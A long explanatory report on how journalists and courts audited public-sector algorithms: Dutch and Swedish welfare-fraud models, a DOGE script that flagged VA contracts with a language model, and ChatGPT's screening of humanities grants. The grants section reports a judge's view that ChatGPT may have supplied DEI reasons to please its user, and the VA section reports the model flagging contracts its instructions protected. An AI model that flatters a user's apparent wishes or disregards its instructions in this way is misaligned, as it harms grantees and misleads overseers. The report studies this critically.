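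Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Testers can also examine a model far more thoroughly than they can examine a caseworker. The reporters rescored 12,707 people as men and then as women, but a caseworker asked to judge the same application twice would remember the first time. A city could send caseworkers matched fictional files, but it would get hundreds of judgements at most, and the staff might notice the test.

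The Participation Council, a panel of benefit recipients and advocates, told Amsterdam in March 2022 to drop Smart Check. Its letter objected that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify profiling everyone. Council member Anke van der Vliet said the council had always considered the caseworkers' existing process discriminatory too. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that reweighting the model for nationality could leave a hard-to-detect bias against groups such as migrant women. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

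An independent commission on the Rotterdam case took a position between the two. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) accepted profiling under strict conditions and noted that profiles drawn up by human experts can discriminate too. They would allow age and missed appointments as criteria but not sex, postcode, number of children or a caseworker's view of someone's assertiveness. They considered Rotterdam's type of model too complex to explain to the people it selected. They would permit more if the checks were meant to help people correct mistakes, because offering help to people with poor Dutch does them much less harm than suspecting them.

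### What the model file leaves out

The reporters could use the file to calculate Sara's score to several decimal places, but they had to interview people to learn how an investigation affects a family. Ceelie's second investigation took more than five months, and she had to explain a €150 birthday present from her brother. Imane, a mother of three, lost her benefits for a month in 2019, borrowed food from neighbours and asked her 16-year-old son to take a job.

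Even these accounts are better evidence of the harm from investigations in general than of the harm from the model. A man the story calls Oran spent three years fighting an accusation of fraud before a court cleared him and the city refunded €6,000. His score was in the top 15%, but his file showed that the city had selected him in a check on single men, without using the algorithm. The model selected at most a third of the people Rotterdam investigated each year. The city issued 2,400 penalties in 2019, but the reporters could not estimate how many followed from selection by the model because they had no breakdown by selection method.

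The file also doesn't record how staff used the scores. Rotterdam says an employee always carried out the investigation, and did so in the same way however the city had selected the person. But an investigator who knows that a computer picked someone might still look harder. Amsterdam planned training to keep staff from trusting the model too much. Either city could have tested for this effect by hiding the reason for selection from a random half of its investigators and comparing the two groups' results.

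The hardest gap to fill is the lack of data on people whom nobody investigated. Rotterdam's training data came partly from anonymous tips and from checks on particular groups, such as men in one neighbourhood. If neighbours report single mothers more often, the data will contain more single mothers who broke a rule, even if they break rules no more often than anyone else. The model will then flag more of them, and the results will feed into the next year's training data. El Aazani and colleagues recommend continuous random checks to break this cycle. Rotterdam did carry out random checks, but the reporters couldn't tell which rows of the training data came from them.

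By March 2023 Rotterdam was using only random selection to decide whom to investigate. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoeningsvoorstel motie 'Check de gemeentelijke check'* (2024), a letter to the city council, reports that 89% of the investigations in 2023 found nothing unlawful. The other 11% is about half the rate of unlawful cases in the earlier random sample. Part of the drop may be because the city had begun to let recipients accept more money from friends and family. If so, a model trained on the older cases would have kept flagging people for conduct the city now allowed.

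## The contract review at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

In June 2025, ProPublica (2025) published an analysis of the code, instructions and answers of a tool built to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. The tool used a language model, so its answers are harder to break down than the Rotterdam scores, where reporters could measure how much each fact about a person changed the result. But its instructions are in plain English, and a careful reader can look for mistakes in them.

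The VA provides health care to more than 9 million veterans and pays private companies for services ranging from nursing homes to landscaping. In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA has said at different times that it has 76,000 contracts and 90,000. On 17 March it hired Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. Lavingia finished the first version of his script the next day, using AI to write some of the code. The script labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE", meaning that the VA could cancel them.

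### What the script did

Lavingia, in *DOGE Days*, a post on his website, outlines the procedure, and ProPublica's reading of the code fills in the details:

1. The script extracted the text of a contract from a PDF.
2. It sent the first 10,000 characters to an OpenAI language model and asked for ten facts, including the supplier, the purpose and the total value. The model was supposed to write "Not found" if a fact was missing.
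3. It sent the same 10,000 characters again, this time with rules for deciding whether the contract was munchable.
4. It compiled the flagged contracts in a spreadsheet file. The model's answers included a short written reason for each flag.

The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which cover the first few pages and contain little more than summary information. ProPublica puts that at about 2,500 words, but 1,700 is probably closer, since English words average roughly six characters with the space. Specialists who read the code were puzzled by the limit because OpenAI sells models that accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model the VA was already paying for.

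The rules ranked contracts by how far removed they were from direct patient care. The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's story, includes the rules' wording.

| Type of contract | Label | What the prompt left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse | Not munchable | Which equipment is "critical" and which therapies have "proven efficacy" |
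| Necessary consultants whose work the VA can't do itself | Not munchable | "Necessary" |
| Services "multiple layers removed from veterans care" | Munchable | What counts as a layer |
| Services that VA employees could easily take over | Munchable | Whether the VA had anyone to do the work |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Munchable | What the phrase covers |
| "Non-performing/non-essential contracts" | Munchable | Both terms |

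The prompt defined direct patient care mainly through examples, such as physical examinations, giving medication and supplying wheelchairs. It contained no information about how the VA operates or which contracts federal law requires. It included an instruction to consider whether maintenance prices were reasonable, but no prices for comparison.

Some instructions conflicted. The prompt protected "maintenance of critical medical equipment" but listed "healthcare technology management" as a service to cut. American hospitals commonly use the second phrase for looking after medical equipment, so a repair contract could fall under either rule.

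The prompt also had a section of clarifications "based on past analysis errors". All of them dealt with contracts that earlier versions had failed to flag. Lavingia thought they probably dated from a session in which a colleague had complained that the script wasn't aggressive enough. Correcting only the missed cancellations tends to produce more false alarms with each round.

### Two errors and their causes

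The model recorded about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica calls these values hallucinations, but it traces at least some of them to figures in the documents the model was given. The model sometimes picked an irrelevant figure from the page, and sometimes the script had given it an outdated version of the contract. That the same wrong figure appeared so often suggests a shared source, perhaps a passage of standard text, though ProPublica doesn't identify one. The underlying mistake was asking a language model for the values when public databases already had the correct ones.

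Adding up the contract values would have exposed the mistake, because 1,100 contracts at $34 million each come to about $37 billion, more than half of the just over $67 billion at which the VA had valued all its contracts.

The wrong values probably didn't cause the "munchable" labels, because in the published code the second request contained the contract's text again, not the facts extracted in the first. An inflated value could still have misled an official who looked at the biggest contracts first or added up the likely savings.

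The flags on internet service have a different cause. The script marked several contracts for internet connections at VA offices as munchable. One answer described the service as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and added that VA staff could probably do the work themselves. Both reasons closely follow rules in the prompt. The exemption for health care IT covered only systems "directly supporting patient care", which an office connection arguably doesn't do. So the model seems to have applied its rules fairly faithfully, but the rules were bad. They tested how far a service was from the patient, when they should have tested whether the hospital could manage without it.

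This diagnosis is probably right, but the answer's wording doesn't prove it. A language model can produce a label for one reason and then write a justification that repeats phrases from its instructions. To confirm the cause, a tester would run the internet contracts 20 times with the "multiple layers" rule and 20 times without it, then compare the number of flags.

In other cases, the model did not follow its instructions. The prompt listed 17 kinds of audit and inspection that the model should never flag, including compliance audits of medical billing, but the model flagged many audit and compliance contracts anyway. In one answer it described the work as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" and still classed it as a soft service. An auditor who read only the prompt would have expected the model not to flag these contracts, so auditors need to see the outputs as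 well.

A third kind of failure was treating missing evidence as a reason to cancel. For a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, the model returned "Not found" for every fact but labelled the contract munchable because there was no evidence that it involved essential care. The contract described the lifts as "critical safety devices", and the prompt protected critical equipment. That passage apparently never reached the model, either because it came after the cut-off or because the script had failed to extract the text. The published rules had no label for a contract with too little information.

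### How the reporters worked

The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) describes the reporting. A source sent ProPublica reporter Vernal Coleman internal VA documents, including a memo about automating the choice of contracts to cut, and later provided a memory card with the code and results from early runs. Coleman's colleague Brandon Roberts went through the script, and ProPublica showed the code and the flagged contracts to half a dozen specialists in AI and government procurement, who all considered the script flawed.

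The reporters then looked up flagged contracts on public contracting websites to see whether and when the VA had cancelled them. They also interviewed people who knew what the contracts were for. At first, Lavingia would speak only off the record. After DOGE dismissed him in May, he went through the code with ProPublica line by line. He had already put a version of the code online in late March, with Musk's permission.

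Neither ProPublica's stories nor GIJN's account mentions rerunning the script. The saved answers are better evidence of what the tool produced at the time, but a rerun would have let the reporters test possible causes and see how often the same contract got a different label.

ProPublica doesn't report how many contracts the script read or what share of the 2,000 flags were wrong. Procurement officers could have read a random sample of 200 flagged contracts in full, judged each flag, and estimated the error rate with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

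The 10,000-character limit applied to every contract, so the reporters could establish that fault for all of them from a single line of code. This was a great advantage of reading the prompt over testing a sample of outputs. It was harder to establish which version of the results officials used. The memory card held results from early attempts, and Lavingia writes that he later built a more polished version inside the VA's computer system, so officials may have worked from a different list from the one the reporters had.

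### What Lavingia and the department replied

Lavingia told ProPublica, "I'm sure mistakes were made," and said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and act on its output. He blamed a lack of time and proper tools. He also said that VA staff had later corrected the contract values and that the department cancelled no contracts "without human review". By his account, he had only given VA employees the list, with the "munchable" contracts at the top and the others below.

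The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and said that VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each contract several times before any decision to cancel. In a later statement to ProPublica, he said the cancellations wouldn't harm veterans' care or benefits. In the statements ProPublica printed, he didn't defend the prompt's wording or the contract values.

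### From a flag to a cancellation

If the department's account is accurate, a wrong flag could do harm only if a reviewer acted on it. ProPublica found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the "munchable" list. One paid for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another paid Columbia University to analyse blood samples for a research project.

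That overlap is weak evidence that the script influenced the decisions. Democratic staff on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs counted 655 cancellations by the end of May 2025, fewer than one in 100 of the VA's contracts. A random selection of 2,000 contracts would have included about 15 to 17 of those 655. ProPublica's count of two dozen is a minimum, so the true overlap may be much larger. But even a large overlap could occur if nobody relied on the script, because officials, like the script, were looking for work that seemed remote from patient care or that VA staff could do.

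The VA began cancelling contracts before the script existed. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) is dated 5 March, 12 days before Lavingia started. He can't have selected those contracts, and they probably account for most of the "nearly 600" cancellations the VA had acknowledged when ProPublica published its story. GIJN's headline about a tool "munching" hundreds of contracts therefore overstates the evidence. ProPublica wrote that it was unclear how many of the flagged contracts the VA had cancelled. Its stories don't give the dates of the two dozen cancellations, so some may have come before the script flagged the contracts.

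Decisions about which contracts to cancel may also have influenced the script. The prompt's list of services to cut includes "case abstracts, casefinding, follow-up services", which are the standard tasks of a cancer registry, a database of patients' diagnoses and treatment. Lavingia, a programmer on his second day, seems unlikely to have thought of these himself. ProPublica reports that DOGE had marked one registry contract "for immediate termination", but not whether this came from the script. If Lavingia's colleagues took examples from contracts they already wanted to cancel, the script would have flagged similar ones, and the match between flags and cancellations would partly reflect those earlier choices.

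A cancellation that followed a flag wasn't necessarily a mistake, either. Another contract on both lists paid for social media tools to recruit nurses. The prompt listed recruitment as a service to cut, so the model followed its instructions when it flagged the contract. Whether the VA should pay for such tools is a policy question. The gene sequencing contract looks like a worse loss, but the reporting doesn't establish whether the VA had a replacement.

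### The human reviewers

In a letter of 13 June 2025 (Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, 2025), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, to investigate. Among other things, they wanted to know which of the contracts identified by Lavingia the department had ended. The Inspector General reported in September 2026 that the VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions in the review, worth about $1.1 billion (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). (A contract can include several actions, such as separate orders.) The total of 2,210 is close to the number of munchable flags, but nothing suggests that the two lists match.

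*The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a post on the blog Bureaucracy Times, reports that contracting officials received 1,049 contract actions on 21 February 2025. They had under 11 hours to assess them, clear them with senior managers and report back, which works out at one every 38 seconds across all the staff involved. Some offices missed the deadline, and one director told investigators that VA advisers and DOGE representatives had ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. Even staff who had time to object were limited to 255 characters to justify keeping a contract, according to an internal email that ProPublica obtained.

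These findings badly weaken the department's claim that it reviewed contracts carefully at several levels. But the rushed day in February and the email both came before the script, so they don't show how much attention staff gave to Lavingia's list. Heckman (2026), in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, reports that the VA generally complied with the requirements for terminating contracts. An official can meet those requirements and still end a contract the hospital needs. Bureaucracy Times' summary includes no finding about the script.

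The department's records of what it cancelled were also poor. *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) describes a list the department gave Congress in May 2025, which included 80 contracts from 2021 to 2024, before Trump returned to office, and put the total value at $120.8 billion. According to Bureaucracy Times, the department listed 1,667 terminations, completed or under way, in a second list in July, of which the Inspector General could confirm 366. Most of the rest were orders that had ended normally, including some for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. The Inspector General attributed the inflated values to a faulty tracking dashboard and to staff who didn't understand contract terms, not to the script. ProPublica was right to check cancellations against public databases rather than rely on the department's lists.

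An investigator trying to link a flag to a cancellation would need the reviewers' records for each contract, showing who received the flag, whether they opened the contract, what objections staff raised and who made the final decision. The dates alone would rule out many cases. Such records can exist, since a court case over humanities grants produced them for a similar review that used ChatGPT.

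Without those records, a tester might be able to use the script's inconsistency. They could run each contract through it 20 times and pick out those that it flagged about half the time. The original labels on these borderline contracts would have been nearly random. If the VA later canceled noticeably more of those labeled munchable than of the others, the label probably influenced the cancellations. The test would need the original code and model, the full list including the contracts below the munchable ones, and an accurate record of cancellations. The VA sent Congress a corrected list in April 2026, but the Inspector General didn't check its accuracy.

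## The ChatGPT review of US humanities grants

A lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants produced the kind of evidence that is still missing for the veterans' contracts. The plaintiffs obtained the question an official asked ChatGPT, the grant descriptions he pasted in, ChatGPT's answers, and the emails and sworn testimony of the people who acted on those answers.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums, archives and documentary films. In early April 2025, notices went out ending more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026), the federal judge in New York who decided the lawsuit over the terminations, calls this the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* describes in detail how the ChatGPT review worked.

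President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff responded by rating the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March 2025 two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government or handled grants before that year. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then used ChatGPT to review the grants.

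On 6 March 2026 the American Council of Learned Societies and two other scholarly associations asked the court to rule in their favour without a trial. The council's index of the evidence, ACLS (2026), lists 39 exhibits, including the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers and the transcripts of Fox's and Cavanaugh's testimony.

### What Fox asked

Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions to ChatGPT with a standard question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. According to ACLS, he also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description".

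He didn't define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. The words "at all" made the test very broad, since almost any project about people has something to do with diversity or inclusion. Like the script for the veterans' contracts, the prompt had no third option for descriptions too vague to judge.

ChatGPT also gave its yes or no before its explanation, so unless it reasoned before replying, the explanation could only justify an answer it had already chosen.

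ChatGPT had very little text to work from. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had read only the short descriptions in the agency's spreadsheet, not the applications or the projects' websites.

The published answers don't quite match the published prompt. One that McMahon quotes, about a history of the plastics industry, runs to more than 170 characters despite a limit of 120, uses the banned phrase "this description" and ends with the hashtag "#DEI", which the prompt doesn't request. McMahon's version of the prompt doesn't include the ban, so Fox may have added it partway through and used different prompts for different grants. The hashtag could have come from an earlier message in the same conversation or from instructions saved in Fox's account. Or the character limit alone may have led ChatGPT to write in the style of a social media post.

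### A museum's ventilation system

Rogelberg (2026) describes one row of the spreadsheet in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*. The High Point Museum in North Carolina had won $349,000 to replace its ageing heating, ventilation and air conditioning system. According to the grant description, the project would improve conditions for the museum's "varied collections", lower energy use and provide lasting public access. ChatGPT answered yes, on the grounds that better preservation served the goal of "providing greater access to diverse audiences".

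The argument is that better air protects the objects, which can then stay on display for diverse visitors. None of this is false, but the same argument would also connect a new roof or a bigger car park to DEI. The passages Rogelberg quotes from the description mention access but not diverse audiences, so ChatGPT may have added that link itself.

ChatGPT also applied the argument inconsistently. Eleven of the grants involved similar equipment, but it flagged only two. The other flagged grant was for the Shelburne Museum in Vermont, and the reason it gave was "environmental sustainability", which isn't DEI in any ordinary sense. Because ChatGPT gave only one answer per grant, nobody can tell whether those two descriptions contained a phrase that the other nine lacked, or whether it would have flagged a different two if asked again.

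The museum had already started the work when the notice arrived. Its director told Rogelberg that the museum recovered about 70% of the award, which implies a loss of roughly $105,000.

Few people would call a ventilation system DEI, but many of the other answers are harder to grade. Schuessler (2026), in *When DOGE unleashed ChatGPT on the humanities*, describes a film about the 1873 massacre in Colfax, Louisiana, where a mob of former Confederates and Ku Klux Klan members murdered dozens of Black men. ChatGPT flagged the film as DEI. Under oath, Fox agreed with the label, and Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chairman, disagreed. Yes is arguably the right answer to a question as loose as "relate at all", and the fault lies in using that question to decide who keeps a grant. Without an agreed definition of DEI, there is no ground truth for calculating an error rate for the whole spreadsheet.

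### How many grants were flagged

| Group of grants | Number |
|---|---|
| Descriptions Fox put to ChatGPT | 1,162 |
| Grants marked as DEI and terminated | 1,057 |
| Grants on DOGE's lists to cancel | About 1,477 |
| Grants from the Biden years that DOGE spared | About 40 |

Rogelberg reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of the grants it assessed, or 91%, but that may be too high. According to ACLS, Fox also marked as DEI, without asking ChatGPT, every grant that NEH staff had flagged as a risk. McMahon gives 1,057 as the number of grants terminated as DEI. If that total includes the grants staff flagged, ChatGPT flagged fewer than Rogelberg reports. Counting ChatGPT's answers in the spreadsheet would settle this.

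The sources also disagree about how ChatGPT's judgements related to the staff's. McMahon writes that Fox used ChatGPT on grants that the staff had cleared by rating them "not applicable", and that ChatGPT flagged most of them. Schuessler and the plaintiffs' statement on the filing, ACLS (2026), describe ChatGPT's list as a replacement for the staff's ratings. Cavanaugh's testimony fits McMahon's version better, because he described the final list as a combination of the staff's ratings and ChatGPT's list. The staff's ratings and ChatGPT's answers are in separate exhibits, so a researcher could compare them grant by grant and measure how often they conflicted.

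DOGE cancelled most of the grants that ChatGPT had cleared by answering no. If ChatGPT said yes to at most 1,057 descriptions, it said no to at least 105. DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years, so it must have cancelled more than 60 that ChatGPT had cleared.

ChatGPT may have changed the outcome for only some of the 1,057 grants it marked as DEI. Of the roughly 460 grants it did not mark, about 420 were still on the lists to cancel and about 40, or 9%, survived. At the same rate, about 95 of the marked grants would have survived without the mark. Even that estimate may be too high, because Fox's keyword search would have caught some of them anyway and the unmarked survivors were largely archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington. On the day of the meeting with NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants with about $322 million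 that could "presumably be clawed back". McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate".

The reasons ChatGPT supplied may have made the cancellations easier to carry out, but nobody can measure that from the totals. If DOGE meant to cancel nearly all the grants from the start, much of ChatGPT's output was paperwork for decisions already made.

### What the emails and testimony added

No amount of testing ChatGPT from outside could have produced the following findings, which McMahon takes from the officials' messages, files and testimony.

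| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fox used ChatGPT to find more grants to terminate | His testimony |
| He copied its reasons word for word into the lists of DEI grants | Matching spreadsheets, and McDonald's testimony |
| The acting chairman didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons | McDonald's testimony |
| Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request to spare some grants | An email of 1 April, and Cavanaugh's testimony |
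| A grant that related to DEI could not go on the list to keep | Cavanaugh's testimony |
| Fox sent the notices, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom | Testimony from both men |

These findings are direct evidence of reliance, the factor in the harm formula that outside testers can almost never measure. They show where ChatGPT's answers went and who could have stopped the process. McDonald tried to stop it in his 1 April email, arguing that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the stated reason showed no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects".

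The emails and the testimony each corrected the other. On 31 March Fox had written to McDonald, "We're getting pressure from the top on this". A reporter with only that email might well have concluded that the White House was driving the cuts, but Cavanaugh testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the line was a tactic to speed McDonald up. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but McMahon didn't believe him, because of McDonald's own email and because McDonald couldn't explain why some grants had survived.

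The government first gave the court 27 documents, which it presented as the complete record. None of them mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete, and the government then produced about 3,700 more documents.

Even this record has gaps. The ACLS statement alleges that DOGE and NEH staff discussed the cuts on Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to delete automatically. McMahon assumed for the sake of argument that some messages were permanently lost, but she declined to penalise the government because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the loss hurt their case or was intended to.

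### Why "intermediary step" failed as a defence

The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of each grant, and that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

This would be a good defence if someone had checked the answers, but McMahon found no evidence of any meaningful check. Neither Fox nor the government could name one case in which Fox had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and let the grant continue. If he had rejected even 1% of the yes answers, the government should have had about ten examples to offer, and it had a strong incentive to find one.

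ChatGPT's answers support McMahon's conclusion. It flagged an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law", and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany for celebrating Dutch colonial culture. A reviewer who read those reasons carefully would surely have questioned at least one of them. Fox and Cavanaugh overrode ChatGPT in some cases, but only to cancel grants it had cleared.

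McMahon also held that the labels ChatGPT produced were legally the government's own, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. On 7 May 2026 she ruled that the terminations had violated the First Amendment by punishing disfavoured viewpoints, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using traits such as race, religion and sex as grounds for cancelling grants. She also found that Congress had not given DOGE any authority to end the grants.

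None of these conclusions required her to decide how accurate ChatGPT was. She wrote that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because DOGE marked a grant for termination once it had the label. The ruling is strong evidence of how officials used the answers, but it was not meant to evaluate the model.

McMahon speculates that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please him. This is plausible because language models tend to go along with what a user seems to want. It would be more plausible if Fox had put all the descriptions into one long conversation, where earlier answers could influence later ones. But the loose wording of the question could explain most of the yes answers by itself.

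McMahon also compares two projects about veterans. ChatGPT flagged a series of discussions on Chinese American veterans but cleared a programme for veterans in West Texas, and the stated reason was that the second one "focuses on veterans". She treats the difference as a distinction based on race, and the stated reasons support her. But like the BBC's photographs of politicians, the two projects are not a true pair for testing the model, because their descriptions differed in more than ethnicity. One programme studied veterans' experiences and the other had veterans reading war literature.

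McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. McMahon had earlier dismissed the plaintiffs' claims about the wider dismantling of the agency, and the council appealed that decision in August 2025, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. According to a notice on the ruling, ACLS (2026), the appeal covers closed offices and programmes, and a hearing was set for 29 May 2026. The appeal does not challenge the ruling on the grants.

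### Running the prompt again

The exhibits contain the prompt and the descriptions, so anyone can enter them into a chatbot. Neither the ruling nor the accounts by Schuessler and Rogelberg mention a rerun. A rerun would be cheap, since running every description 20 times, with a new session for each run, would produce 23,240 short answers.

The most useful thing to measure would be how stable the labels are across repeated runs. If a model flagged the High Point description in 20 of 20 runs and cleared the nine other ventilation grants every time, something in the wording would explain the difference. If it flagged all eleven about a fifth of the time, the choice of those two museums would look like chance.

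A tester could also change the prompt by removing "at all", adding a definition of DEI or asking for the explanation before the label. Making each change separately would show how much each choice contributed to the number of yes answers. Replacing "Chinese American" with "West Texas" in the veterans' description would turn McMahon's comparison into a proper paired test.

A rerun would test a model that is almost certainly not the one Fox used, because OpenAI has replaced its models several times since March 2025. McMahon's description of the review gives neither the ChatGPT version nor its settings, so a tester would have to look for them in the spreadsheets and transcripts. If a new model flagged only 40% of the grants, the tester couldn't tell whether the model had changed, Fox's ChatGPT account had contained extra instructions, or the original answers had influenced one another. The odd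 hashtag is a reason to take the possibility of extra instructions seriously.

A new model may also treat these particular descriptions more carefully than ChatGPT did in 2025. Its training data could include news reports that mock the ventilation answer, and if it can search the web, it could find the court's opinion.

High agreement between the old and new answers could also be misleading. Two sets of random answers, each 91% yes, would still agree about 84% of the time (0.91² + 0.09²). The tester should look instead at the 105 or so descriptions that ChatGPT originally cleared. Random answers would clear only about nine of them again, so if the new model cleared 80, that would be good evidence that both models were responding to the same features of the text.

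The court knows from the spreadsheets, emails and testimony that Fox had copied the answers into his lists and that McDonald had objected. Even a perfect match wouldn't show either of those things.

### The tariff formula

On 2 April 2025, the day Fox ended most of the grants, Trump announced new tariffs on imports from most of the world. Reporters and economists soon worked out that the government had set the higher rates by dividing the US trade deficit in goods with a country by US imports from that country and halving the result, with a minimum tariff of 10%. For China, a deficit of about $295 billion divided by imports of about $439 billion gives 67%, and half of that is the 34% that Trump announced. The government's published formula had two extra terms, but their values, 4 and 0.25, cancel out.

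People then asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for a simple way to set tariffs that would even out trade deficits, and got much the same calculation. Many took this as a sign that officials had got the formula from a chatbot.

The match showed that a chatbot could have produced the formula, but a person could easily have produced it too. Dividing the deficit by imports is an obvious way to base a tariff on trade deficits, and the testers' questions had already pointed the chatbots towards deficits. The chatbots and the officials could also have drawn on the same published arguments about trade.

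How much a match should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it would have been without a chatbot. Suppose that chatbots suggest this formula 80% of the time, and that an official working alone would choose it 40% of the time. The match then doubles the odds that officials used a chatbot. Someone who had thought this 20% likely should now think it 33% likely, which is still well short of probable. (The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the second one.)

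A match on an unusual detail would be much stronger evidence. An official working alone would almost never write that a history of plastics was "#DEI", so the spreadsheet would have pointed to a chatbot even if Fox had denied using one. The tariff formula has no detail that unusual, so an investigator would need early drafts, chat logs or testimony from the people who wrote it to find out where it came from.

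## What access outside investigators can get

The scholars who sued over the humanities grants got the prompts and emails through the court case. Most outside investigators aren't suing, so they ask the agency for its records, search what it has already published, or find someone else who has a copy.

| Route | What it has produced | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Rotterdam's code and, under threat of court action, its trained model | Exemptions for privacy, fraud control and business secrets |
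| Public register | Names and stated purposes of tools | The agency writes its own entry |
| Lawsuit | The humanities prompts, answers and testimony | Someone with a legal claim has to sue, and the case may take years |
| Leak | The script for the veterans' contracts | Nobody can plan for one, and the leaked version may be an old one |
| Cooperation | Tests on Amsterdam's real applicants | The agency can refuse, or limit what it shares |
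| Another public body | Results of Swedish benefit investigations | The body has only what it collected for its own purposes |

Investigators can sometimes get an agency's own audit through an information request. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* mentions that the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, obtained the welfare department's internal assessment of a model that vets benefit payments. Officials reported "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Statistical significance doesn't measure the size of a disparity, and even a small gap can be significant when a model screens many thousands of claims. Other agencies have no such audit to release. France's family benefits agency confirmed to reporters that it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam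 spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Contractors can also limit access. When Amnesty International studied Denmark's welfare algorithms, the IT company NNIT declined to give more details of its contracts, citing confidentiality obligations, according to Amnesty's account on GIJN.

Public registers are most useful for finding out what to request. Germany, Switzerland and Britain publish lists of government AI tools, but the lists have gaps. Swiss newspapers have written repeatedly about GovGPT, a chatbot for federal staff that doesn't appear on government websites. Entries can also be wrong. For example, Rotterdam incorrectly stated that its welfare model didn't process age.

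### Sweden's Social Insurance Agency

Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom of information laws, but its Social Insurance Agency was the least open of the agencies that Lighthouse Reports approached in nine countries. The agency pays parents who stay at home with a sick child, and it used a machine learning model to choose which applicants to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes dozens of requests, hundreds of emails and two court cases over three years, starting in October 2021. The agency withheld nearly everything Lighthouse Reports asked for, including the number of people its models had flagged. It argued that the information would help fraudsters avoid detection.

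The reporters then asked for figures they knew the agency had already published in its annual reports. The agency replied that these were confidential. Officials can't have weighed the actual risk of disclosure, at least for that request.

After the agency refused to release the dataset, the reporters got it from the ISF, the independent inspectorate that supervises the agency. The ISF had reported in 2018 that the model didn't treat applicants equally, and the reporters asked for the data behind that report. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, the dataset covers 6,129 investigations from 2017 and records whether each one found a mistake. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

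| Groups compared | Selected by the model | Wrongly flagged, among people with no mistakes | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 times as often | 1.7 times as often | Lower for women |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | Higher for foreign background |
| Without and with a degree | 3.3 times | More than 3 times | Higher without a degree |
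| Below and above median income | 3 times | More than 3 times | Higher below the median |

For people with a foreign background, the agency could have defended the model much as Northpointe defended COMPAS, because a flag was more likely to be right for them. That defence doesn't work for women, who did worse on both measures. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men. The sample included only about 460 men and 590 women, so if a fifth of applicants made mistakes, the margin of error on the difference is about five percentage points. But mistakes alone could explain why the model picked women 1.5 times as often only if about 24% of women and 16% of men made them, and a sample of this size would probably have shown a gap that wide.

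The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that a wrong selection isn't a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But investigations can delay payments, and some parents told the reporters they had been left without money for essentials.

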